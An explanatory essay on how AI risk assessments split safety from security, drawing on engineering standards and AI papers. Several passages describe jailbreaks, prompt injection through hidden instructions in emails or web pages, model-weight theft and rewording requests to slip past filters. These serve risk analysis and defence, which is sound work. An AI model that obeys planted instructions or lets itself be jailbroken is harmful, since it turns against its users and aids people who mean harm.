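# Safety, security and the attacker: what an AI developer's risk assessment should cover

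## What safety and security mean, and which harms each covers

Before an AI developer (the company that trains a model) releases its product, it usually assesses what harm the product could do. This assessment draws on two engineering disciplines. Safety engineers keep a system from causing unacceptable harm, and have traditionally focused on accidents and failures. Security engineers protect a system, and whatever depends on it, from deliberate attack. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that the two disciplines have long been separate in aviation, nuclear power, chemistry and the power grid. People from both now work on AI.

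Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to poison a relative without a doctor noticing, and the chatbot helps him plan it. The software worked normally, and nobody broke into the company's servers. The developer's safety team had checked whether the chatbot gives honest patients wrong medical advice, and its security team had checked whether an intruder could reach the model. Neither team had checked whether the chatbot would help a paying customer kill someone. The case raises the question of which team's assessment should have covered him.

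### Hazards, risks and attackers

A safety engineer starts from hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an autopilot that pitches an aircraft's nose down without a command. In hazard analysis, engineers list such circumstances after they have described the system's surroundings and what the system must do there, and before they write the safety requirements that remove or reduce each hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby report that investigators trace modern aircraft failures to this early stage, where requirements fail to deal with a hazard, and never to the later check that the software meets its requirements. A hazard left out of the assessment tends to get no requirement and no test.

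ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and treats a system as safe when no intolerable risk remains. Zhao (2026) sets out both definitions in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"). Under this definition of risk, a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can rank close together. Safety standards and product law also use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses the maker did not intend but should expect, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Texts differ on whether the term covers malicious use.

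A security engineer starts from an attacker, or adversary, meaning a person or group that deliberately tries to cause harm by using a system or interfering with it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary succeed. A threat model states which attackers the engineers are considering, what those attackers want and what they can do. Nuclear regulators set an official one, called the "design basis threat", which describes the attacker that a licensed plant must be able to defend against. Unlike a metal fatigue crack, an attacker looks for the weakest point and changes plan when a defence appears.

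The man with the chatbot is an attacker in this sense, although he never touched the company's computers. He committed misuse, which is a user's deliberate use of an AI system to harm someone else. The developer may have built in safeguards, measures meant to stop the system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The man may have needed a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, or he may simply have asked. If he reached the chatbot through a pharmacy chain's app, the chain is the deployer, the business that builds the model into a product or service, and its risk assessment might also have covered him. If a library book would have served him equally well, the model's marginal risk, meaning what it added to the harm he could have done by other means, was small.

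### Drawing the line by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intended. In their scheme, safety deals with unintended harmful outcomes, from software faults to misaligned objectives, and security deals with intentional attacks.

When Alice sends Bob a message, noise on the line may garble it. She therefore sends a checksum too, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and compares his result with the checksum. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But an adversary on the line, Eve, can change the message and replace the checksum with one she computes from her own version, so Bob's comparison still succeeds. For Bob to detect Eve's change, Alice needs to send a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that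 only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot compute a valid code for her altered message.

The example shows that a defence can work very well against chance and still be worthless against a person, so the two problems call for different tools and training. Much of the case for keeping the disciplines apart starts from this difference. But the example varies only the cause of the damage, and in both halves the damage is to the message itself. If Alice sends Bob a blackmail letter, the authentication code will certify that it arrived exactly as she wrote it, and Bob will be harmed even though every part of the system worked. The poisoner's case is of this kind, and the checksum example doesn't cover it.

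### Drawing the line by direction

Bloomfield and Rushby use the words in what they call their classical sense. Safety concerns harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment may do to the system. A plane flying into a mountain is a safety matter. A hacker corrupting the plane's navigation data is a security matter, and also a safety matter if the plane then hits the mountain. Zhao adopts this distinction but cautions that it is not a complete definition, because a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes harms the train, which may then harm its surroundings.

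On this view, safety covers harm regardless of who started it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a safety analysis of AI must consider consequences that begin with faults inside the system, such as a model's invented facts, and those that begin outside it, for instance with "rogue users". They still describe safety as concerned with "unintended" consequences, as do Lin and colleagues. The two groups seem to differ over whose intentions count, since the customer intended the poisoning but the engineers who built the chatbot did not.

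### Why misuse has no settled owner

Crossing the two questions, whether anyone meant the harm and which way it runs, gives four cells.

| | Harm to the world | Harm to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | A chatbot gives wrong medical advice and a patient follows it. By intent: safety. By direction: safety. | Lightning knocks out the data centre that runs a model. By intent: safety. By direction: security. |
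| **Deliberate** | A user gets a chatbot's help in planning a poisoning. By intent: security. By direction: safety. | An attacker slips false examples into a model's training data. By intent: security. By direction: security. |

The definitions agree about the wrong medical advice and the corrupted training data, but disagree about the lightning and the poisoning. The disagreement about lightning matters little, because reliability engineers already plan for power failures. (Few people would call a thunderstorm a security problem, and Zhao's version of the formula refers to threats in the environment, which mostly excludes storms.) The disagreement about the poisoning matters much more, because it can leave the harm with neither team, even when each applies a reasonable definition correctly. A safety team that sorts harms by intent can say that a deliberate act belongs to the security team,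 and a security team that sorts by direction can reply that the harm belongs to safety because nobody attacked the system.

Even within the intent-based scheme, it is unclear whether a user who deliberately misuses a system is a security threat. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as one, but they formally define AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. A user who asks a plain question and gets a plain answer has attacked none of these. The definition fits better if he used a jailbreak, because he has then defeated at least part of the system.

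Qi and colleagues discuss critics of jailbreak research, who say that the bomb-making advice extracted from models is naive and impractical, so breaking the safeguards does no real damage. A security engineer can answer that the safeguard is itself worth protecting, and that its failure is a security failure even when it causes little harm in the world. This answer gives researchers a reason to fix a weak safeguard before it is used with a more capable model. It also means that assessors may count one jailbreak twice, as a broken safeguard and as a harm to the world, or not at all.

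A user's intent is also hard to judge. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area of users who give a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and they cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that such users provoked into offensive output. A developer who sees only the text of a request often cannot tell whether the user is writing a novel or planning a poisoning. A team responsible only for accidents would have to know the user's intent to decide whether it should handle the case.

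Other definitions do not settle the question. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), on AI systems that act for a user, uses safety to cover unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial" and security to mean protecting the system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, mixes the two methods. It defines safety as concerning harm that a system does to its environment, while security "addresses intentional misuse", so the poisoner fits both definitions. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) found agreement that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data theft, but no such agreement about AI safety, which some experts say includes jailbreaks.

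The definitions of safety and security matter because people use these words to write rules and set budgets. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation, a government funder of research, ran a programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded work on securing them against adversaries. They also imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attackers without saying so, while policymakers take the phrase in its narrow sense and leave attackers out, so both sides believe they have agreed.

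### Other industries and other languages

People confused "safety" and "security" before today's chatbots. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviewed existing definitions of the two words because people who protect critical infrastructure come from many engineering disciplines and kept misunderstanding one another. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental, the same two contrasts that make up the table above. The framework places each industry's definitions on a common map, which shows what engineers in that industry take for granted. The paper applied it to the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. The framework lets an engineer from a power station and one from a telephone company discover, early in a project, that they are using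 one word for different things, though it does not pick a correct definition.

In France, the meanings of the words for safety and security can vary by industry. *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, follows the common industrial usage, in which *sécurité* means safety from the risks inherent in a hazardous industry and *sûreté* means security against outside threats, the reverse of what an English speaker might expect. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* also uses *sûreté* for protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in nuclear safety, where the word covers accidents.

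Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian has *bezopasnost*. Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, argues that sharing one word causes practical problems. In his example, reviewers examine a self-driving car's safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough for the road. An attacker could get past the check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car perceives obstacles. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask whether the hazard list is complete but never ask for a threat model. Zhao proposes using *anbao*, a word associated with guards and protection, for security. English speakers already have two words and still disagree about the poisoner, so a second word will only partly help Chinese engineers.

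### The British institute that changed its name

In November 2023 the British government founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave working definitions of AI safety and AI security and included both in the institute's scope. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". AI security meant protecting AI systems from attacks that might disrupt, damage, steal or leak them. A poisoner's use of AI would have come under safety. The institute's testing priorities listed first the help that models might give to malicious people in fields including cyber-crime, biology and chemistry.

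On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fifteen months earlier, the institute's own definitions had put these deliberate harms to the world under safety. The same people continued to study misuse, which was now labelled security. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

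That seems fair for misuse, but for other subjects it is harder to square with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test. The press release stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He also wrote that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, so the institute was still concerned with AI systems that do harm on their own, even though it was now named for security. The new name seems to reflect how grave a harm is and whether it involves national security or crime, rather than the intent behind the harm or its direction.

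In July 2026 the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* transferred responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without mentioning safety or security.

### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers differ widely in their access and aims, so a developer who has addressed one kind may have done nothing about the others.

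A user who misuses an AI system has a legitimate account and wants the system to work. The victim is someone else, perhaps a person who has never used AI. Keeping intruders out doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because the developer gave the user access. Developers defend against misuse by building safeguards into the model and monitoring how people use it.

A hijacker turns somebody else's AI system against its owner. Suppose an assistant can read a company's email and send files. An outsider emails the company a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential documents, and the assistant obeys. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads to turn it against its own user or operator. The user is a victim here, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. Usage is loose on this point too, and Lin and colleagues also use the term when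 an attacker forces a model past its own filters. In the email example, the outsider first subverts the system, and the system then harms the company. Qi and colleagues describe such a chain as a security failure that ends in the kind of harm safety engineers try to prevent.

Some attackers want to steal the model itself by copying its weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Both definitions class this theft as a security matter. A thief can run the model on private machines, remove its safeguards and escape the developer's monitoring. The thief may then misuse the model in ordinary ways, but the developer can no longer intervene. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal them, and the assessment has to cover misuse by people the developer cannot observe.

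An insider is an employee or contractor who already has access. Lin and colleagues list malicious insiders alongside hackers, criminal organisations and states. An insider can steal the weights, corrupt the training data or switch off a safeguard, which can enable users to misuse the model. If intent separates security from safety, these acts are security problems. If the direction of harm separates them, the classification is less certain, because Bloomfield and Rushby count people as part of the wider system, so a saboteur on the staff is a case of the system harming itself. Zhao avoids this difficulty by including both internal and external threats under security. A developer that considers only outside attackers can overlook threats from its own staff, including the people who wrote its safeguards.

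## The case for leaving attackers to a separate security assessment

A developer could leave the poisoner out of its safety assessment altogether. Its security engineers would cover him, and anyone else who means harm, in a separate assessment with its own staff, methods and documents. Someone can favor this approach while taking attackers very seriously, because they think specialists will handle them better.

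### Why the work might go better apart

Several of the best arguments for separation come from Johnson and Kelly (2019), who think it can go too far. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* reviews methods for merging safety and security work on safety-critical systems, and reports that engineers had not widely adopted any of them.

Safety engineers assume that a system's operator means well, while security engineers assume that someone is trying to attack it. An engineer can estimate how often a motor will fail from the record of similar motors, but there is no such record for an attack that no one has tried. *Assuring Safety and Security*, Johnson's doctoral thesis (2020), quotes medical-device guidance that treats the likelihood of an attack as a subjective estimate. If an assessment lists attack likelihoods and failure rates in the same column, its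 readers may mistake a guess for a measured rate. Johnson and Kelly also warn that a single combined score discards too much information about uncertainty.

Lin and colleagues make a similar case for AI. They want safety researchers to focus on testing and aligning models with human values, and security researchers to focus on modelling adversaries and cryptographic defences. They would divide regulation the same way, with safety regulation covering testing before release and security regulation covering cybersecurity standards and incident response.

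Security assessments also go out of date faster than safety assessments. Johnson and Kelly point out that several major security patches can appear in less time than a joint analysis takes. A team that had to redo the whole assessment after every patch would never finish. With separate assessments, the security engineers can keep revising theirs while the safety engineers' findings about wrong medical advice, for example, remain valid.

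Secrecy is another reason to keep the reports separate. Safety engineers generally value openness, because a company that explains its near miss may spare another company an accident. Security engineers may have good reason to keep a weakness secret until someone has fixed it. A developer that merged the two reports would have to restrict the safety findings or expose the weaknesses. Separate reports solve only part of this problem. Johnson and Kelly observe that a safety argument has to explain openly why a system will not cause harm, which also shows attackers where the system is weak. If a developer publishes a statement that its chatbot's safety rests on one filter, attackers know to target that filter, even if the security report is confidential.

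Merging the assessments could also leave one side short of staff and money. Johnson and Kelly describe safety teams as often large and well established, and security teams as small and short of qualified people. Some merged methods depend on long workshops, typically four days for one method, and a small security team may be unable to send anyone. The safety engineers may then settle the security questions themselves, and be overconfident because they don't know what they are missing. In an AI company, safety could be the side left short, if urgent work on jailbreaks took people away from slower work on accidents. A company can also understaff or underfund a separate security team, but a manager or regulator will notice a thin security report more easily than a thin chapter in a longer report.

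### How safety standards exclude attackers

Many safety standards already divide the work this way. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting off the supply to an overheating chemical reactor. Standards for particular industries borrow heavily from it. Clause 1.2 of the second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), excludes precautions against unauthorised people who might damage the safety system (item l) and requirements for security policies and the services that put them into effect (item m). Engineers must still consider malevolent acts when they analyse hazards, but they have to look elsewhere for the defences. The chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* examines the standard clause by clause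 and concludes that the standard requires no specific action to improve cybersecurity.

The third edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), keeps the division. Outside the hazard and risk analysis, it sets no requirements for malevolent action and refers readers to other standards, including the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. In the *Functional safety* draft that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment, the old item (m) reappears as item (n). The draft also calls it essential to protect against any reasonably foreseeable threat that a cybersecurity assessment identifies, so safety engineers would at least have to act on what the security engineers found. The final vote on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027. One participant in the standards work disliked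 an earlier draft and predicted in a mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, that many people would be unhappy because it had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity.

The OPC Foundation, an industry body, writes specifications that let factory equipment from different makers exchange data. Its safety specification contains no security requirements, according to the *Security policy* clause. Whoever builds the final installation must carry out a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443. People who test a product against the safety specification do not check its security, because they assume that the underlying mechanisms already provide enough. That assumption is reasonable as long as somebody else checks it. In another version of the clause, the OPC Foundation acknowledged that the specification was of meaningful use only where someone had adequately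 reduced the risk of attack.

Safety standards for cars and trains had similar gaps. After hackers showed in 2015 that they could remotely control a Jeep's brakes and steering, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues reported in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard of the time, did not mention security. The railway standards mentioned security but excluded it from their scope, except for protection against unauthorised access. Hänninen and colleagues explain that people who write such standards consider only failures and some foreseeable misuse, so they leave out intentional abuse.

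Standards bodies have tried to connect safety and security. BSI's *Industrial process measurement control and automation* explains that IEC TR 63069, a separate technical report, gives guidance on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. IEC also refers readers of IEC 62061, its machinery safety standard, to another separate technical report for specific security measures.

An AI developer can copy this arrangement only in part. The attacker whom a factory safety standard leaves out is usually someone who interferes with the equipment, and IEC 62443 covers such attacks. The poisoner doesn't interfere with the AI system, so a separate security assessment would cover him only if its written scope included misuse by ordinary customers.

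### The same division in AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential research agenda, focused mainly on accidents. According to Lin and colleagues, the problems it covered included avoiding harmful side effects, exploring safely and supervising systems at scale. A cleaning robot breaking furniture on its way to a stain would be an accident, whereas a burglar taking control of the robot would be a security problem. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged security as a closely related field. Narrowing a research agenda does little harm, because other researchers can still study the rest. Qi and colleagues note that Hendrycks and others later classed many security problems as AI safety problems.

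Funders have drawn the same line. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded research on defence against adversaries. Qi and colleagues contrast it with Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported defences against attacks on AI systems. Researchers turned away by the first programme could try the second. But if DARPA had cancelled its programme, the foundation's rules would not have required it to replace the lost funding.

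According to Qi and colleagues, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommends that people working on safety learn from fields such as transport and healthcare, and it refers people working on security to the institute's Cybersecurity Framework. A developer that follows the whole framework will address both safety and security, even if different people do the work.

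### Judging a safeguard against its own threat model

Separate assessments can also help a developer interpret its test results. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters that check what users send and what the model replies. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that attackers could easily get round the training with jailbreaks, and that the filters were vulnerable too. They argue that these measures still reduce accidental harm, although people sometimes cite such failures as evidence that the safeguards don't work. They recommend that assessors judge the measures separately with and without an adversary.

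Suppose a filter catches 98 of every 100 dangerous answers that a health chatbot would otherwise give to honest patients, but a skilled attacker can get past it every time. The developer can fairly claim in the safety assessment that the filter prevents most of this accidental harm, but has to report in the security assessment that it gives no protection against a skilled attacker. Averaging the results and calling the filter "moderately effective" would understate the benefit to patients and overstate the protection against attackers.

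Qi and colleagues support their argument with a 2019 finding by Hendrycks and Dietterich that a defence attackers had learned to bypass could still make image classifiers substantially better at handling common kinds of image corruption. That result makes the argument plausible for chatbots, but a developer would still have to test its own filter on ordinary conversations.

The same reasoning limits what a developer can claim. A company that has tested its filter only on honest patients has learned little about how well the filter stops poisoners. It has also learned little about people in between, such as a man who asks for help with a poisoning but gives up at the first refusal. A filter might stop him even if a skilled attacker can always beat it.

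### Harms that fall between two teams

The main objection to separation is that both teams can do their work properly and still miss a harm. Hänninen and colleagues argue that a product can be certified as safe even though an attacker could use it to cause an accident. They add that companies tend to aim for the certificate rather than safety under all conditions.

They looked for such omissions in a system of vehicles that carry material through an underground mine. An operator above ground can drive some of the vehicles remotely, so work can resume while dust and gas from blasting still make the tunnels dangerous for people. The researchers first did a preliminary hazard analysis under the machinery standard. They then widened their description of the system to include people who might misuse it and the connections those people might reach, and analysed it again. They found new hazards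 and new ways for the system to become dangerous, which the first analysis had missed because their root causes did not count as failures.

The researchers were testing their own method, and they don't list or count the hazards they found, so the case doesn't show how large the gap is. The gap arises because an analyst who looks only for failures has no reason to record the hazard of a vehicle that works perfectly but obeys an intruder.

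The teams can also create problems for each other. Johnson gives the example of a firewall that blocks a safety message, such as a command to stop a machine. Each team may be satisfied with its own work, because the firewall blocks unwanted traffic and the machine stops when it receives the command. If the teams discuss their work only at the end of the project, changing the design will cost more.

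### Johnson and Kelly's framework

Johnson and Kelly propose keeping the assessments independent but deciding in advance what information the teams will exchange and when. In a thesis, Johnson divides the process into five steps and applies them to an insulin pump.

The teams start with a joint meeting, where they agree on their goals, a dictionary of terms and "synchronisation points", the stages of the project at which they will exchange information. The dictionary can keep separate safety and security definitions of a word such as "likelihood", as long as everyone understands how they relate. For the pump, existing medical-device guidance provides three synchronisation points, which Johnson treats as a minimum. The teams might add others to check whether a security control contributes to a hazard or a safety requirement creates a vulnerability.

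The teams then work separately. In the second step, each team plans its analysis, identifies the information each task needs and records what is missing. In the third, each builds an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. For example, the pump's safety engineers claim that they have adequately reduced the danger of a command for too much insulin. Their evidence is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. The security engineers have a similar diagram that shows attacks and the defences against them.

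In the fourth step, experts from the two teams link their documents. They connect the event "malicious issuing of commands" in the fault tree to the same event in the attack diagram, where it is something an attacker might achieve. A safety engineer can then see that a new attack threatens a safety claim without having to understand how the attack works.

The fifth step, updating, continues for as long as people use the product. In October 2016 the public learned of vulnerabilities in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. The pump sent unencrypted messages and was only weakly paired with its set-up device, so a remote attacker could trigger a dose the patient had not requested. Johnson traces these weaknesses through the linked diagrams. The weaknesses let an attacker bypass the defences and send a wireless command. In the fault tree this counts as malicious issuing of commands, which undermines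 the claim about excess insulin. The experts still have to decide what to do, which might mean recalling the pump, but the diagrams show them which claim has failed.

Johnson built this example largely from documents that other researchers had published. It shows how the links work, but it cannot show that two busy teams would have maintained them or noticed the problem in time.

### What the exchange requires

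For the framework to work, each team must know early what it will need from the other, and must keep its documents current and in a form that the other team can link to. The teams also need a reasonably complete list of what Johnson calls interaction risks, which pass from one discipline to the other, as with the firewall. Somebody must have the authority to settle conflicts, since Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist from one side could do it alone. The teams also need confidentiality rules, and the framework includes steps for restricting what they share.

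Johnson says that researchers have yet to work out how many synchronisation points a project needs and what information the teams should exchange at each. Her case studies evaluated the framework only in part, and she concludes that it has "some utility". She also acknowledges that experts find indirect effects hard to trace. In one of her examples, a thief tries to copy the machine-learning model inside a more advanced pump by replaying commands to learn how it behaves. The thief doesn't want to hurt the patient, but the commands might still cause an overdose. A security team could easily treat this as intellectual property theft and never mention it to the safety team.

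An AI developer might make each discovery of a serious jailbreak a synchronisation point. The security engineers would report which safeguard the jailbreak defeats, and the safety engineers would check which of their claims relied on that safeguard. A claim that the chatbot never explains how to poison someone would no longer hold, though a claim about honest patients might still hold.

This works only if the safety engineers have already written down a claim or hazard that the jailbreak affects. The pump's fault tree included a malicious command before anyone linked it to the attack diagram. If the safety engineers had listed only accidental failures, the tree would have had no entry to link the security engineers' discovery to. So even when the assessments are separate, the safety team has to consider attackers enough to include them in its hazard analysis, though it can leave the details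 of attacks and defences to the security team.

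## The case for putting attackers in the safety assessment

Some engineers want to make attackers a full part of the safety assessment, not just list them among the hazards. They think a developer can't call a chatbot safe until it has addressed the risk from people who will try to use the chatbot to hurt someone.

One argument is that an assessment meant to prevent deaths should cover both a chatbot that fatally poisons an honest patient through careless advice and one that gives a murderer accurate advice on poisoning someone, because the victim dies in both cases. Leveson (2020), an engineer who has developed new methods of safety analysis, proposes one definition that combines safety and security. She points out that people can define the words however they like, and recommends the definitions that best help engineers prevent harm. She also wants security engineers to look beyond protecting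 information and keeping intruders out.

Another reason to include attackers is that safety claims rest on assumptions an attacker could make false. Engineers may assume, for example, that a sensor reports the true temperature or that nobody has switched off a filter. In *Security-informed safety* (2023), NPSA, the British agency that advises on protective security, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores the effects of security.

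The argument from the victim applies to the poisoner even if he only asked a plain question. The argument from assumptions applies to people who defeat part of the system, such as a user with a jailbreak or an outsider who plants a prompt injection. Most of the evidence from other industries also concerns such people, so it supports including the poisoner less directly.

### An intruder at the chemical reactor

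In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gives the example of a chemical reactor. The hazard is overheating, because the chemicals give off heat as they react. Engineers estimate how often the reactor will overheat and how much harm could follow. If the risk is too high, they add a safety function. In this reactor, sensors measure the temperature, and when it rises too far, a controller shuts off the incoming chemicals and opens vents to lower the pressure.

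An intruder who gets into the control system can create the hazard by letting in more chemicals. He can also make it more frequent. If engineers assume from experience that the reactor will overheat at most once a year, and the intruder overheats it every day, it may wear out much sooner than they expected. Finally, he can disable the safety function, either by blocking the sensor readings or by changing the program so that it shuts off the chemicals but leaves the vents closed.

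Some invented numbers show how wrong this can make an analysis. Suppose the safety function fails once in every 1,000 times the reactor overheats. If it overheats once a year, the engineers expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If it overheats once a day, they should expect an accident in less than three years, even though every component is as reliable as before. If the intruder disables the safety function first, the next overheating causes an accident.

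Replacing the damaged equipment may not help. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin describes an electrical protection device that normally malfunctions once a year. An intruder reprograms it through the building's smart meter. Someone notices and replaces the device, and the next day the intruder reprograms the new one.

Attackers have already targeted safety functions. In December 2017, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of TRITON, malicious software that targeted a safety controller used in plants around the world, according to *Cyber Security and Safety* (2020). The Institution of Engineering and Technology wrote this code of practice with the centre.

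An attacker can make a health chatbot less safe in three ways. He can create a hazard by hiding instructions in a web page that make the chatbot recommend the wrong dose. He can disable a safeguard with a jailbreak. He can also make a rare failure common by trying repeatedly. Suppose the chatbot's filter misses 2 in every 100 dangerous answers. A patient who asks one question will probably not see one, but a user who rewords a dangerous request 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. Qi and colleagues note more generally that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million times.

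### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 leaves defences against attackers to other standards, but clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition includes attackers in the hazard analysis. It requires engineers to identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and "reasonably foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action". The clause lists misuse and malevolent action separately, so "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not seem to include malice in this standard.

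If the engineers find that a malevolent act is reasonably foreseeable, the clause says they should analyse the security threats. Clause 7.5.2.2 adds that they should then analyse the system's vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Engineers therefore have to look for hazards that an attacker could cause, but the standard only recommends the threat and vulnerability analyses that follow.

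IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to process plants such as chemical works, is stricter. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the plant's safety systems, though a note allows this duty to fall on the company that operates the plant. The assessment has to describe:

- the devices it covers
- the threats, including deliberate attacks and human error
- the possible consequences and how likely they are
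- any further risk reduction the system needs, from design to maintenance
- the measures taken against the threats

Clause 11.2.12 then requires a design with enough resilience against the risks identified.

Ladkin thinks both standards require too little action. He checks them against a list of weaknesses that Chatham House, a London research institute, found at nuclear plants in 2015. Operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room, and staff left factory passwords unchanged. He judges that the measures in the two standards would not eliminate any weakness on the list. IEC 61508 requires analysis, and a record in the safety manual of whatever security measures the engineers have taken. IEC 61511 requires controls on access to sensitive equipment but doesn't say who should have access. A plant might trust its security guards with access, for example. Guards can patrol in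 pairs to watch each other, but one guard can't necessarily see what the other is typing.

This criticism fits IEC 61508 better than IEC 61511, whose clause on resilience requires engineers to act on what they find. A general standard also can't list every weakness in every device. Ladkin himself points to guidance on specific devices from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Newer editions have changed little. In its February 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, IEC called protection against foreseeable cyber risks "essential", but IEC's (2026) summary of the final text omits that statement and limits the security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. The document set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contained the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 with its 2017 amendment, so Ladkin's criticism of that standard still applies.

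IEC TR 63069, the guidance on using the safety and security standards together, uses the term "security environment" for an area where all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. Safety engineers who assume such an environment can leave attackers out of their calculations, but their conclusions then depend on the countermeasures working. The IET advises engineers to assume instead that the environment is always hostile.

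### Adding attackers to a machinery standard

In their study of the mine vehicles, Hänninen and colleagues wanted to add attackers to the safety assessment in a way that companies could use for certification, so they worked within IEC 62061, an existing machinery standard.

They added people to the system description, from employees and subcontractors to competitors and criminals, and entry points such as USB ports, wireless links and software update connections. They recommend that several teams write this description together, because safety engineers are unlikely to know every connection in a modern system.

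The hazard analysis assumed that people with malicious intent could cause failures. Each new hazard was rated on the same scale as the accidental ones, and all were ranked in a single list by priority. The rating determines how rigorously engineers must develop the protection. Where the safety standard had no suitable protection, one came from the security standards. The advice is also to record whether each hazard comes from a failure or an attack, because the right protection may depend on it.

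The researchers say they found the new hazards "quite easily". Because they don't name the hazards, other engineers can't check whether a careful analyst using the ordinary process would have found them too. The method does show that a company can include attackers and still follow the standard's process.

Using one scale is difficult because the rating under IEC 62061 depends partly on how often engineers expect something to happen. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin argues that engineers can't estimate this for an attack, since it depends on whether somebody has a motive. He would rate a weakness by the severity of the hazard and by how few obstacles remain for an attacker. At the lowest of his five levels, nobody knows about the weakness. At the second, someone knows about it but has no way to exploit it. At the third, a working exploit exists. At the fourth, there is also a way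 to get it into the system, and at the fifth, someone has already installed it.

On Ladkin's approach, an attack that uses only what a system already offers to the outside world gets the top rating as soon as a working exploit exists. A jailbreak is such an attack, since the attacker only has to type it. A developer that learns of a working jailbreak for poisoning advice would therefore give it the top rating without having to guess how many poisoners will use it.

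### Starting from losses with STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec, which Leveson helped to devise, extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in complex systems. Analysts start by listing unacceptable losses, which are usually far fewer than the possible attackers, and consider who might attack only late in the analysis. At a nuclear plant, one unacceptable loss is a release of radioactivity, which the plant has to prevent whether the cause would be a worn valve or a saboteur.

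Next, the analysts draw a diagram of the people, organisations and machines that control each part of the system, with commands going down and information coming back up. For each command, they ask how it could lead to a loss. A controller might give a harmful command, fail to give a necessary one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let one run too long or not long enough. The system might also carry out a correct command badly.

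The analysts work out what could cause each of these problems only after completing the earlier steps. Those steps are the same in STPA and STPA-Sec, but STPA-Sec now adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. A controller with wrong information can give a harmful command even when none of its parts has failed. When the Stuxnet software attacked Iranian centrifuges, the control system had too low a figure for their speed and ordered them to spin faster when they were already at their maximum. A faulty sensor could have led to the same command.

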